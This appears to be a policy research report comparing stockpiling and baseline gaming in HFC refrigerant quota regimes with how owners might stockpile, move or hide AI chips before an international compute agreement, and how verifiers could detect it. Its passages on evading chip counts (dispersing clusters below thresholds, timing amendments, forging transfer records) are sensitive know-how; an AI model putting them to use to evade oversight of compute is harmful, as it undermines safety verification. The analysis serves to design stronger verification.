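When the EPA wrote its rule for 2024 to 2028, it considered adding 2020 and 2021 to the record. It decided against this largely because importers had brought in so much in 2021, the last year without limits. EPA (2023) reports that HFC imports that year were about 215% of the 2020 level. The next largest yearly rise since 2011 had been about 67%. Five companies accounted for roughly 97% of the net increase, and one importer said it was still selling from large stocks it had built up before the limits.

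These companies may have wanted to sell stored gas later without using allowances, to win larger shares if the agency ever counted 2021, or both. The agency had promised to reconsider its method before 2024, so they could still hope for larger shares. A baseline in the past therefore protects later quotas only if companies believe that the baseline years will not change.

The pandemic complicates the comparison, because low imports in 2020 would make the 2021 rise look larger. But a general recovery would probably have spread the increase over many more importers. The evidence of stockpiling in 2020 is thinner. An importer, IGas, argued in court that the agency was only speculating about stockpiling that year, and that companies could have stockpiled long before Congress took an interest. The 2021 surge is little evidence against this. The agency pointed to congressional hearings and bills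 in 2020, but it also relied on the pandemic and on the disruption that new shares would cause. Judge Pan (2025), writing for a federal appeals court in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected the challenge.

European importers had done much the same seven years earlier. The European Union adopted its HFC limits in April 2014 and applied them from January 2015. The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) reports that bulk HFC imports rose by just over 90% in 2014, to 122,781 tonnes. Companies placed 272 million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent on the market that year, 61% more than in 2013. If they stored the whole increase, they stockpiled about seven months' sales at the 2013 rate.

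The amount placed on the market had fallen steadily from 2010 to 2013, so ordinary growth does not explain the jump. The agency thinks stockpiling is the most probable cause, but it suggests two others. New importers expected only small quotas, so 2014 was their best chance to sell freely. Some companies may also have learned that they had to report their gas only after the quota system drew attention to the rule. If so, part of the increase was gas missing from earlier figures.

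What happened to the stock is less clear. In February 2016, the industry body EFCTC (2016) said much of it might still be available that year and asked governments to check. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs* suggests the stock was holding down prices, which many experts had expected to rise. Companies' sales were 8% below the EU limit in 2015 and 4% below in 2016, according to the EEA's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2017* (2017).

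All this fits a market that was partly using stockpiled gas. But Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* also reports that new supply in 2015, although far below 2014, was still nearly 12% higher than in 2013. If customers used no more gas than they had in 2013, the stockpile would have grown in 2015. Without figures for how much gas companies held, nobody can say when they used it up.

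### Years announced in advance

In 2007, governments agreed to phase out HCFCs faster. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* set developing countries' baseline at the average of 2009 and 2010 and froze their production and consumption at that level from 2013. Companies had more than a year to prepare before the baseline period began.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, used both past and future years as baselines. The baseline was 2011–2013 for developed countries and 2020–2022 for most developing countries. Negotiators had discussed several competing ranges of years in July 2016, according to a UNEP note. Later years probably appealed to developing countries because their use of refrigerants was growing quickly, and a past baseline would have tied their limits to earlier, lower use.

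For China, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明* gives the formula as

HFC baseline = average HFC level in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

Because of the last term, inflating the HCFC baseline also inflates the HFC baseline. If Chinese companies had produced extra HCFCs equivalent to a million tonnes of CO₂ in each of 2009 and 2010, they would have raised the HCFC baseline by a million tonnes and the HFC production baseline by 650,000.

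Chinese HCFC makers had another reason to overproduce in those years. Under a UN carbon-credit programme, they could earn money by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of HCFC-22. Inside Climate News (2021) reports that the credits were so lucrative that companies made surplus HCFC-22 just to destroy more HFC-23. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped paying for the credits in 2013. China's HCFC production quota for that year was 426,400 tonnes, but we cannot tell from the quota alone how much of the underlying output came from real demand, the credits or a race for quota.

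The evidence of a race for HFC quotas is much better. According to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), Chinese companies had seen refrigerant prices rise once HCFC quotas began, and some hurried to finish HFC plants before 2020. Securities Times' *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* (January 2023) reports that Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 46% more HFCs to outside buyers in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32% lower. Its profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million.

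By the end of the baseline period, HFC-32, the main gas in new home air conditioners, sold for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne but cost about 18,000 to make. Plants could produce roughly twice what they sold.

| Gas | Output in 2021 (tonnes) | Capacity in September 2022 (tonnes) | Output as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 244,000 | 502,000 | 49% |
| HFC-125 | 157,000 | 342,000 | 46% |
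| HFC-134a | 151,000 | 335,000 | 45% |

The losses could be a sensible investment. At 5,000 yuan a tonne, a company that sold one extra tonne in each of the three years lost 15,000 yuan. If quotas matched average sales, it gained the right to make about one tonne every year from 2024. Guosen Securities (2024) gives a price of 34,500 yuan in September 2024. If the cost of production was still 18,000, one year's sales at that price would have repaid the three years of losses. Strong demand for air conditioners also helped push up the price, so companies could not have counted on such a quick return.

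According to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*, the Chinese government froze new production capacity for five common HFCs on 1 January 2022, two years before the treaty required a limit on production. This limited the race to raise output, but existing plants already had so much spare capacity that companies could still produce more in the last baseline year.

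Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released* gives China's 2024 production limit as 1.853 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. China's consumption baseline was about 900 million tonnes, according to VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*. Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising* puts actual consumption in 2023 at 769.4 million tonnes, about 15% lower, so the consumption limit initially left room for growth. Some or all of that room came from the 65% term in the baseline formula, which would have raised the baseline even if no company had sold any gas at a loss. China's total HFC quota for 2026 is 797,845 tonnes of gas, less than 1% more than in 2025, according to the appliance industry body CHEAA.

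### How much growth would have happened anyway

China's HFC industry was expanding long before the baseline years were chosen. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions* summarises estimates of the country's emissions based on air measurements at Changdao, a station in northern China. Emissions of three HFCs rose from 7.1 million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022, an average increase of about 22% a year. A broader measure, which includes gases from aluminium smelting and the power industry, grew by 127% between 2005 and 2018, according to IGDP's *F-Gases Reduction Efforts and Perspectives in China* (2024). HFCs were also replacing HCFCs as China cut HCFC quotas. Much of the output in 2020–2022 would therefore have occurred under any baseline.

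Prices help distinguish the race from this growth. Rising demand usually raises prices, but Juhua's prices fell by almost a third while its sales grew by almost half. Ordinary overcapacity and weak demand during the pandemic could also have pushed prices down. Companies' own explanations are stronger evidence. Yonghe, a smaller producer, stopped making HFC-32 in late 2022 because it expected its sales record to earn enough quota. A representative of another producer, Sanmei, asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. These statements show the motive, but not how many tonnes it added to the national baseline.

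Air measurements cannot provide that number, because refrigerants leak slowly. Suppose a country's equipment holds a million tonnes of a gas and leaks 10% a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If companies sell an extra 50,000 tonnes to quota-seeking customers, emissions rise by only about 5,000 tonnes the next year. Gas stored in sealed tanks adds almost nothing, and exported gas leaks in other countries. The three gases in the Changdao study also do not include HFC-32, which producers were selling at such heavy losses.

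Measuring gases in the air is a better check on production that continues for years. In 2018, scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a gas that governments had banned almost a decade earlier. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare* (2022) describes how the agency's investigators traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China's foam industry, which the treaty's own monitoring had missed. Emissions fell significantly in 2019 after the Chinese government acted. However, NOAA's *2022 Ozone Assessment* (2022) notes that only some regions have enough measuring stations to compare their emissions with official reports.

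### Quotas based on chip holdings

A treaty that granted quotas in proportion to the AI chips each country held would reward the same behaviour. Companies and governments would buy chips before they needed them, perhaps run them at a loss or leave them idle, and declare them all truthfully.

A baseline for chips would also be easier to inflate than one for gases. A refrigerant maker has to keep up its sales throughout the baseline period, because the treaty counts what it produces each year, whereas a chip bought once stays in the count. If the baseline were one day's holdings, 36,000 chips delivered the day before would all count. If it were the average over 36 months, the same chips arriving in the last month would add only 1,000.

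Owners could also exploit the unit of measurement. If the quota were set in H100-equivalents, they could buy old, inefficient chips cheaply to enlarge their baseline, then replace them with newer ones of the same total speed. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to do this by excluding chips that had seldom been used, but they would need reliable records of use.

The refrigerant cases contain more evidence of real overbuying and overproduction than of invented figures, perhaps partly because regulators could check the paperwork. The EPA, for example, accepted late claims from importers if it could verify them against customs forms or shipping documents. False claims about chips would be at least as easy to catch, since inspectors could also count the chips.

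Using past years as the baseline would remove the reward for buying chips late, but the American imports of 2021 suggest that it would not prevent stockpiling by itself. European companies could sell the gas they had imported in 2014 without counting it against later quotas. A treaty that capped only new chip purchases would similarly exempt chips bought before the cap began, whereas a cap on total holdings would count them even if they were in storage.

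A past baseline would also become outdated much faster for chips than for refrigerants. If a country's computing capacity doubled every year, a cap at 80% of its holdings two years earlier would leave it with 20% of what it has now, and few governments would sign that. Countries that own few chips today would probably ask for later baseline years, as developing countries did for refrigerants, and their companies would then have time to buy more chips before those years.

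## How notice, baseline dates and later checks change the incentive to hide

Refrigerant makers wanted large figures because their quotas depended on them. If an agreement limited, monitored or destroyed the chips that owners declared, they would be tempted to leave some out. Hiding chips pays when

value of hiding them > cost of moving and idling them + (chance of discovery × penalty)

The value of hiding chips is whatever the owner would lose by declaring them, so it depends on the terms of the agreement. The penalty for being caught includes the loss of any chips that inspectors find. Suppose a firm owns 10,000 H100s worth $300 million, and the agreement will destroy half of all declared chips. By hiding them all, the firm saves $150 million worth of chips. If moving them and leaving them idle for three months costs $40 million, the firm gains unless the chance of discovery times the penalty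 exceeds $110 million.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed to deter the firm |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1 billion |
| 25% | $440 million |
| 41% | $270 million |

Confiscating all the chips would cost the firm $300 million, which is enough only if the chance of discovery is above 37%.

A firm that leaves hidden chips switched off loses more money the longer it waits. If it could rent out an H100 for $2 an hour, it gives up about $17,500 a year, so in less than two years it loses more than it paid for the chip. A government can accept that loss and will worry more about retaliation or the collapse of the agreement.

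### What the cases suggest about each term

| Case | Value of hiding | Cost of moving and idling | Chance of discovery | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | High, because hidden chips can do banned work | Rises with the number of small sites | Good above 10,000 chips, doubtful near 1,000 | Sanctions, or disruption of the project |
| Plan A | Low for a decade, if computing power drives progress | Not estimated | High over several years | Probably the end of the deal |
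| Early buying | Chips were hard to replace later | Mostly storage | High, since sellers keep accounts | None for lawful purchases |
| Smuggling | High profits | False papers, replicas, middlemen | Perhaps 25% | Prison, for those whom US courts can reach |
| Chips abroad | Use of chips barred at home | Low for renting, high for moving machines | Moderate | Loss of future supplies |
| Soviet tanks | Fewer tanks to destroy | Transport and decay | Near certain | Delayed ratification |
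| SS-23 missiles | Allies kept them | Low | Low for about five years | A finding of bad faith |
| Iraq | High for a government that feared for its survival | Evacuation, then secret destruction | High over years of free access | Threats from the Security Council |
| North Korea | Possible bomb material | Disguising two waste sites | High for the mismatch, low for its size | A finding of breach |
| South Africa | Low once it had given up its weapons | Not tested | Fairly high, given the factory records | Not tested |
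| Refrigerants | Reversed, since larger figures earned larger quotas | Sales at a loss | High for invented figures | None for real output |

A chip's price can understate its value to the buyer. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A buyer in that position would pay far more than the list price to keep a chip, so it would take a correspondingly larger penalty to make the buyer give it up.

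Penalties look weakest in the arms-control cases. The United States had influence over Moscow while it could still refuse to ratify the conventional forces treaty, but had little left when Russia missed its deadline in 1995. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyses how well inspectors could enforce limits on AI chips, but leaves open what governments should do once they find a violation. Even a very high chance of discovery deters no one if nobody acts on what inspectors find. Negotiators could make a response more likely by agreeing on the penalty in advance, such as cutting a party's quota by three chips for every hidden chip found.

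### Long and short notice

Longer notice makes hiding cheaper, because the owner can redirect new deliveries instead of unplugging working machines. Suppose a firm has 100,000 chips and receives another 4,000 each month. Without interrupting any work, it can send 4,000 chips to an undisclosed site with one month's notice, or 40,000 with ten months' notice. If it instead hid 40,000 working chips at once and they stood idle for 90 days, it would lose about $170 million in rent.

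The chip trade fits this pattern. Huawei had 203 days before the memory rule took effect and stored about a year's supply. But the firms that ordered H20s received at most 29% of their order before the licence rule. IFP concludes that governments should plan further ahead and update their controls faster.

Very short notice makes honest owners hurry, which leads to mistakes. A country that overlooked 2% of its 2 million chips would omit 40,000 from its declaration, more than the 30,000 that a search as thorough as Plan A's would miss.

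Honest mistakes on this scale also make cheats harder to identify. Suppose one country in five hides chips, and every country that does so leaves a gap between its declaration and outside records. If half of the honest countries also leave a gap because they had only two weeks to prepare, then only a third of the countries with gaps are cheating. If more time cuts the share of honest countries with gaps to 5%, then 83% of the countries with gaps are cheating, and a gap becomes a good reason to send inspectors.

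Negotiators can avoid most of this conflict by choosing the baseline date and the reporting deadline separately. They could announce on a Monday that declarations must describe holdings on the previous Friday, so that owners have no warning of the date, and then allow four months to prepare the declarations.

### Freezes, staged deadlines and corrections

Under an interim freeze, governments forbid some or all transfers of chips while they negotiate. Owners who want to make a banned transfer before the count then have to hide the transfer itself, which costs more and involves more people who might talk. The freeze has to start as soon as governments announce it, because owners would rush to move chips before a freeze announced for the following month.

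New sales are the easiest to freeze, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could halt production if necessary. A freeze on moving chips already sold would affect thousands of owners, many with ordinary reasons to move machines, and would burden them heavily if talks lasted two years. Requiring owners to report each move would be less disruptive and would still give inspectors a record.

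*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that national authorities would already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and that governments might voluntarily disclose their largest sites. An appendix sets out staged deadlines. The last column of the table gives MIRI's estimate of how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit.

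| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Days to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 |

Each deadline except the one in the top row falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run. On the first day, national and international personnel would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. According to MIRI's draft, this should secure most chips quickly, because a few sites hold most of them. The two-year stage for the smallest clusters is hard to reconcile with Article V, which allows 120 days for all of them.

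The schedule is weakest against an owner who links small sites. A hundred sites with 100 chips each would each appear to have until day 100, but if they worked together without losing efficiency, they could pass the limit in little more than a day. The linked sites would legally be one large cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover the link. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research acknowledges that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread training over many smaller ones. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that scattered training will lose little efficiency, so they want checks to cover small data centres too.

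A correction period lets owners amend a declaration without penalty for, say, six months. This helps honest owners who find chips in a forgotten storeroom, and lets owners who hid chips declare them without being punished. But it also encourages owners to hide chips, watch where inspectors go, and amend the declaration just before a visit. To prevent this, negotiators could end the right to amend as soon as inspectors ask about a site. They could also keep penalties for forged documents and for chips moved after the baseline date. Most of Iraq's repeated admissions in 1991 would have come too late under the first rule, because inspectors had already begun to find evidence.

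Governments can also reduce the incentive to hide chips by paying owners for those they declare. The MIRI draft suggests buying chips, subsidising electricity at monitored sites, and paying a reduced price for broken chips so that nobody secretly repairs them. In the $300 million example, a firm paid the full price of every destroyed chip would have no financial reason to hide any. Compensation would not deter a government from hiding its own chips, because the government would be paying itself.

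### Look-back dates

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that governments announce talks on 1 March and choose 1 February as the look-back date. Owners then account for their chips as follows:

1. Each owner lists the chips it held on 1 February, with serial numbers where they exist.
2. It lists all the chips it has acquired since then, and all those it has sold, sent abroad or destroyed.
3. Inspectors add the acquisitions to the February stock and subtract the documented departures. The result is the number of chips the owner should still have.
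4. The owner shows inspectors those chips.
5. For each chip that left, the recipient confirms that it arrived, or the owner proves its destruction.
6. Any chip that nobody can show or explain counts as still belonging to the owner.

If an owner had 100,000 chips in February, then bought 30,000, sold 20,000 and scrapped 5,000, it should have 105,000. If it can show only 98,000, it must explain the other 7,000. Under an agreement to destroy half of each owner's chips, it would have to give up 52,500 instead of 49,000. Transfers remain lawful, but they no longer take chips off the record. An owner who wants to hide chips now needs a false buyer or a false scrapping certificate as well as a hiding place.

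The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, but each party must declare whether it has transferred or received chemical weapons since 1 January 1946. If the amount exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year, the party must name the supplier and recipient countries, give the dates, and say as precisely as possible where the weapons are now. If both countries have joined the treaty, both must report the transfer, so inspectors can compare their accounts. Parties must also declare production facilities they have had since 1946. MIRI's draft says governments have declared 97 such facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

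The chip trade already uses a baseline date on a small scale. According to an analysis from Fudan University, US guidance requires buyers of controlled chips to show an established business record from before October 2022, when the first general export rule came out. A shell company created later to get around the rule has no such record. Megaspeed, which was founded in 2023, would also fail the test.

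Many old records will be missing. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this by letting a party report whatever information it still has on transfers between 1946 and 1970 and explain why the rest is unavailable. For chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a data set that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers have matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, although they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gap of about 5% would exist even if no one tried to deceive inspectors.

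Chip stocks grow so fast that an old baseline date would cover few of the chips a country has today, and inspectors would depend mainly on the list of later purchases. The MIRI draft would check such purchases against several years of sales records from chip designers, server manufacturers and rack vendors.

Forged records have to match the copies that outsiders hold, which was a problem for the smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper. A government that controls the buyer, the seller and the customs office can make the records match more easily.

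Owners will object that nobody told them to keep such records, and governments may not want to disclose past sales that were lawful but secret. Negotiators can partly address these concerns by punishing only false statements about past transfers, not the transfers themselves. But under the sixth step, an honest owner could still lose chips for lacking a receipt it had no duty to keep. Negotiators could allow 1% or 2% of chips to go unexplained, but cheats would then use the whole allowance.

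Some holders may also have foreseen the talks and moved their chips before the look-back date. MIRI published its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in November 2025, so a look-back date before then would already be more than a year old. Negotiators who choose an earlier date catch more of these moves but find fewer complete records.

### Repeated checks

Owners who get through the first inspection still have to keep their chips hidden from later ones. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a hidden stock each year, independent of earlier years, the chance that they find it within *n* years is

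1 − 0.9ⁿ

If inspectors have an independent 10% chance of finding a hidden site each year, they have a 41% chance of finding it within five years. In practice, the checks are unlikely to be independent, because a site that escaped one search may have features that help it escape the next. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding any given site in one half of the hidden sites, and no chance of finding those in the other half.

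| Years | Independent checks | Half of the sites cannot be found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Both columns start at 10%, but the second can never exceed 50%. Inspectors who repeat the same search every year therefore gain less than those who change their methods. If satellites have a 10% chance of revealing a site in a given year, sales records 15% and whistleblowers 5%, and the three are independent, their combined chance is

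1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 27%

Harack and colleagues likewise recommend combining imperfect methods so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

Repeated checks deter much less if the owner needs the chips only briefly. A hidden cluster of 30,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 98 days. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the cluster each year, the chance that they find it during the run is only about 3%. They might find the chips later, but by then the owner could have copied the finished model and erased the logs. An owner who expected the model to bring a decisive advantage might not fear a penalty at all. To deter such a run, inspectors need to do most of their searching in the first weeks, while a reserve that a government wants to keep for years will face many later checks.

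The agreement also has to last long enough for repeated checks to have a good chance of finding hidden chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow together lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If checks have a 10% chance of finding hidden chips each year, the chance over two years is only 19%.

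Whether 10% a year is realistic depends on the size of the hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. If inspectors visited 100 data centres at random each year, they would have an 8% to 30% chance of reaching a particular large one, but at most a 1% chance of reaching a particular small one. These chances apply only if the hidden site appears on a list of data centres.

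Small sites are also harder to identify from satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They add that inspectors cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively conceals it.

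If the agreement also tracked every new chip, later inspectors would benefit because the owner of a hidden stock could not add to it or replace old chips with more efficient ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the yearly improvement in chips' computing power per watt as a factor of about 1.6. At that rate, after five years new chips would need only about a tenth of the electricity for the same computing power. A hidden site full of old chips would still use as much electricity as before, and would be no harder to detect.

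### How much a bad count matters

Some agreements need a much more accurate count than others. Suppose a country hides a share *h* of its chips, and inspectors then destroy a share *c* of the chips they have counted. The country keeps

(1 − c)(1 − h) + h

of its original stock. If it hides 5 chips out of 100 and the agreement requires a 90% cut, inspectors destroy 85.5 of the 95 they have counted. The country keeps the other 9.5 as well as the 5 hidden chips, or 14.5% of its original stock instead of 10%.

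| Share hidden | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 50.8% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% |

If two countries start with equal stocks and only one hides 5% of its chips, that country has 5% more chips than its rival after a 50% cut. It has 45% more after a 90% cut, and about six times as many after a 99% cut. Deeper cuts also raise the value of hiding each chip, because an owner saves half a chip for each one it hides from a 50% cut and nine tenths of a chip for each one it hides from a 90% cut.

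Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, has proposed an agreement that would depend on this arithmetic, in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached a certain level of capability. Greenblatt thinks a well-run comprehensive deal would probably be better, because both countries could keep using their chips for safety research and ordinary business. But inspectors can check that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can check what a working chip is computing.

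Greenblatt expects each side's intelligence agencies to estimate the other's chip total to within 5% fairly easily, which he considers accurate enough for a minimal version of the deal. He doesn't expect active concealment until quite late, so ordinary business records should exist for most chips. Governments could improve the estimates by trying to prove their totals to each other during the talks.

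One commenter found this plausible but was much less confident. Two public estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025, from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, differed by 50%, and the commenter doubted that intelligence agencies would do much better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also have good reason to distrust production records from American companies, and the United States might distrust Chinese records. Negotiators would have less time to settle these doubts in a crisis. The commenter added that deeper cuts require more certainty, using roughly the same 90% example as above.

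Smuggling makes the 5% figure look optimistic for China. For a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, an error of 5% either way is a range of 200,000. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone had a range more than six times as wide. Chinese firms have been hiding chips from US authorities for years, even if their government has not begun to hide its own. Still, Greenblatt is probably right that an early count would be easier, since a state that has not yet decided to cheat has no reason to falsify its records.

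The two countries could weaken the incentive to hide chips by agreeing to destroy a fixed number instead of a fraction of their stock. If each had to destroy 1 million, a country with 2 million would gain nothing under that rule by declaring only 1.9 million. But they would still need good estimates of each other's stock to choose the number and to judge how many chips remained.

### Do old chips matter?

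One view is that governments should concentrate on the factories and accept that they will never find some of the older chips, because factories produce so many new ones. If the world's stock doubles every year and an agreement tracks all new chips, hidden chips that start as 5% of the total fall to 2.5% after one year and about 0.2% after five. Chips also break down. If a tenth of the hidden chips still working fail each year, only 59% will work after five years.

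The MIRI draft argues that the danger comes from the "absolute number of unmonitored chips" rather than their share of the total. A hidden cluster that can train a prohibited model today can still do so after the rest of the world has built a hundred more like it. MIRI adds that some other plans implicitly depend on finding old chips, for example to fit them with monitoring devices. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat old chips as a separate problem. If governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, but any chips they miss could still be used to break it.

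Which side is right depends on the agreement's aim. A shrinking share is reassuring if the aim is to stay ahead of any secret project, as in Plan A, but not if it is to rule out every model above a fixed size, as in MIRI's draft. Better training methods strengthen MIRI's case. If they improve threefold each year, the rate its draft cites, then after five years 59,000 surviving chips could match what 14 million can do today.

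The argument for ignoring old chips also assumes that production continues. If an agreement halted production or destroyed most monitored chips, new chips might never outnumber those hidden at the start. For example, if 5 of 100 chips were hidden and 90% of the other 95 were destroyed, the hidden chips would make up about a third of those left, and that share would not shrink without new production.

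## What evidence of chips moved before a declaration would look like

Owners who buy, ship or write off chips because a count is coming have reason to start once they can foresee it and finish by the baseline date. The distinctive sign is therefore a change in behaviour that fits between those two dates. Data centres grow, move and close for many other reasons, but those changes rarely begin with the first press report of a treaty and end on the baseline date.

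### Comparing the notice period with other months and other owners

A verifier can compare owners' chip purchases during the notice period with their own earlier trend, and then with purchases by owners the agreement would not affect, such as firms in countries that will stay outside it. The table gives invented figures for average monthly purchases before and during a ten-month notice period.

| | Year before the first reports | Notice period | Growth |
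|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in a country that will join | 20,000 chips | 30,000 chips | 50% |
| Firms in countries that will stay outside | 10,000 chips | 12,500 chips | 25% |

If purchases in the joining country had grown only as fast as those outside, its firms would have bought 25,000 chips a month. The excess is

(30,000 − 20,000 × 1.25) × 10 months = 50,000 chips

These are chips that firms probably bought because of the agreement. They are not necessarily hidden, since the firms may declare every one.

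As with export deadlines, a drop in purchases after the baseline date would point to early buying. If the firms keep buying 30,000 chips a month, growing demand is the better explanation. This test fails if the agreement caps new purchases, because purchases would then fall anyway.

The result depends on when the verifier thinks the notice period began. Suppose the firms heard rumours and started buying 30,000 a month two months before the first press report. The verifier would count those two months as part of the earlier trend, which would raise the trend's average to 21,667 and cut the apparent excess from 5,000 a month to about 2,900. This problem is realistic because Chinese purchases of high-bandwidth memory were rising months before the press reported that the United States might restrict it.

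The outside firms are also a fair comparison only if the rush doesn't affect their purchases. When chips are scarce, extra purchases by one buyer leave fewer chips for others. If the outside firms would have bought 13,500 chips a month without the rush, the true growth in demand was 35%, and the estimated excess falls to 3,000 a month.

Negotiators can make the comparison easier by choosing a baseline date that doesn't come just after a normal peak in write-offs. Many companies clear out old equipment at the end of their financial year, so mid-February would be a better date than 1 January.

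### Traces of each move

The same comparison works for exports, write-offs and electricity use. The table lists what each move might leave behind.

| Move | Trace | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Orders surge, then drop after the baseline date | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | A new product, or fear of a shortage |
| Stockpiling | Deliveries exceed what the buyer's sites can power | Sellers, electricity companies | A data centre is behind schedule |
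| Relocation | Re-exports to non-parties rise | Customs offices, freight companies | Cheaper electricity or new customers abroad |
| Relocation | A site loses electrical load and does not regain it | Grid operators, satellite analysts | An upgrade to more efficient chips |
| Relabelling | Write-offs cluster just before the count | Auditors, insurers, scrap dealers | The end of the financial year |
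| Relabelling | Serial numbers stop appearing in repair and support records | Manufacturers | The warranty has expired |
| Dispersal | Many new sites sit just below the threshold | Landlords, removal firms, electricity companies | A firm wants small clusters near its customers |
| Any | Staff describe moves that are missing from the records | Interviewers, whistleblower offices | A faulty memory or a grudge |

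Trade records capture only some re-exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese government records also showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. At the same price per chip, the 50 shipments contained roughly 440 chips, about 0.1% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named and expects the true volume to be much larger. If a verifier searches trade records and finds nothing, that is therefore very weak evidence that no chips were moved.

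Even a very large stock of chips near a border can have an ordinary explanation. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If a count had been a month away, a verifier might well have thought that somebody had moved them out of the mainland.

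To judge whether a company has written off too many chips, a verifier needs to know how many normally fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips would expect to replace about 375 in ten months. If it wrote off 3,000, eight times as many, it would need to explain why. The estimate is rough because it is based on only about five replacements a year. Owners also write off working chips once newer ones are cheaper to run.

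The same rate helps interpret serial numbers that stop appearing. A group of 30,000 working chips should need about 135 replacements a year, so a year without any repair requests would be very unusual. A group of 100 would need no replacements in nearly two-thirds of years. A lack of requests is therefore informative only for large groups, and even then the chips may be in storage or with a repair firm that does not report to the manufacturer.

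A drop in electricity use is similarly ambiguous. If 10,000 H100s leave a site, its load falls by about 7 megawatts, plus the power for cooling. If the owner instead replaces them with B200s of the same total computing capacity, the chips' load falls by about 2.6 megawatts. An inspector who knows only that the load fell by 2.6 megawatts cannot tell an upgrade from the removal of 3,700 H100s. Delivery records for the B200s would help distinguish the two.

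Dispersal should produce an unusual number of sites just below the agreement's exemption limit. Under MIRI's threshold, a site with two ordinary H100 servers is exactly at the limit. Many such sites would exist without any treaty, so the verifier should look for an increase in their number after the threshold became public.

### The chip balance and its margin of error

A chip balance brings these records together. Here is one for a country with about 2 million chips.

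| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 2,300,000 |
| Transferred out | −200,000 |
| Destroyed | −100,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,000,000 |
| Declared | −1,970,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

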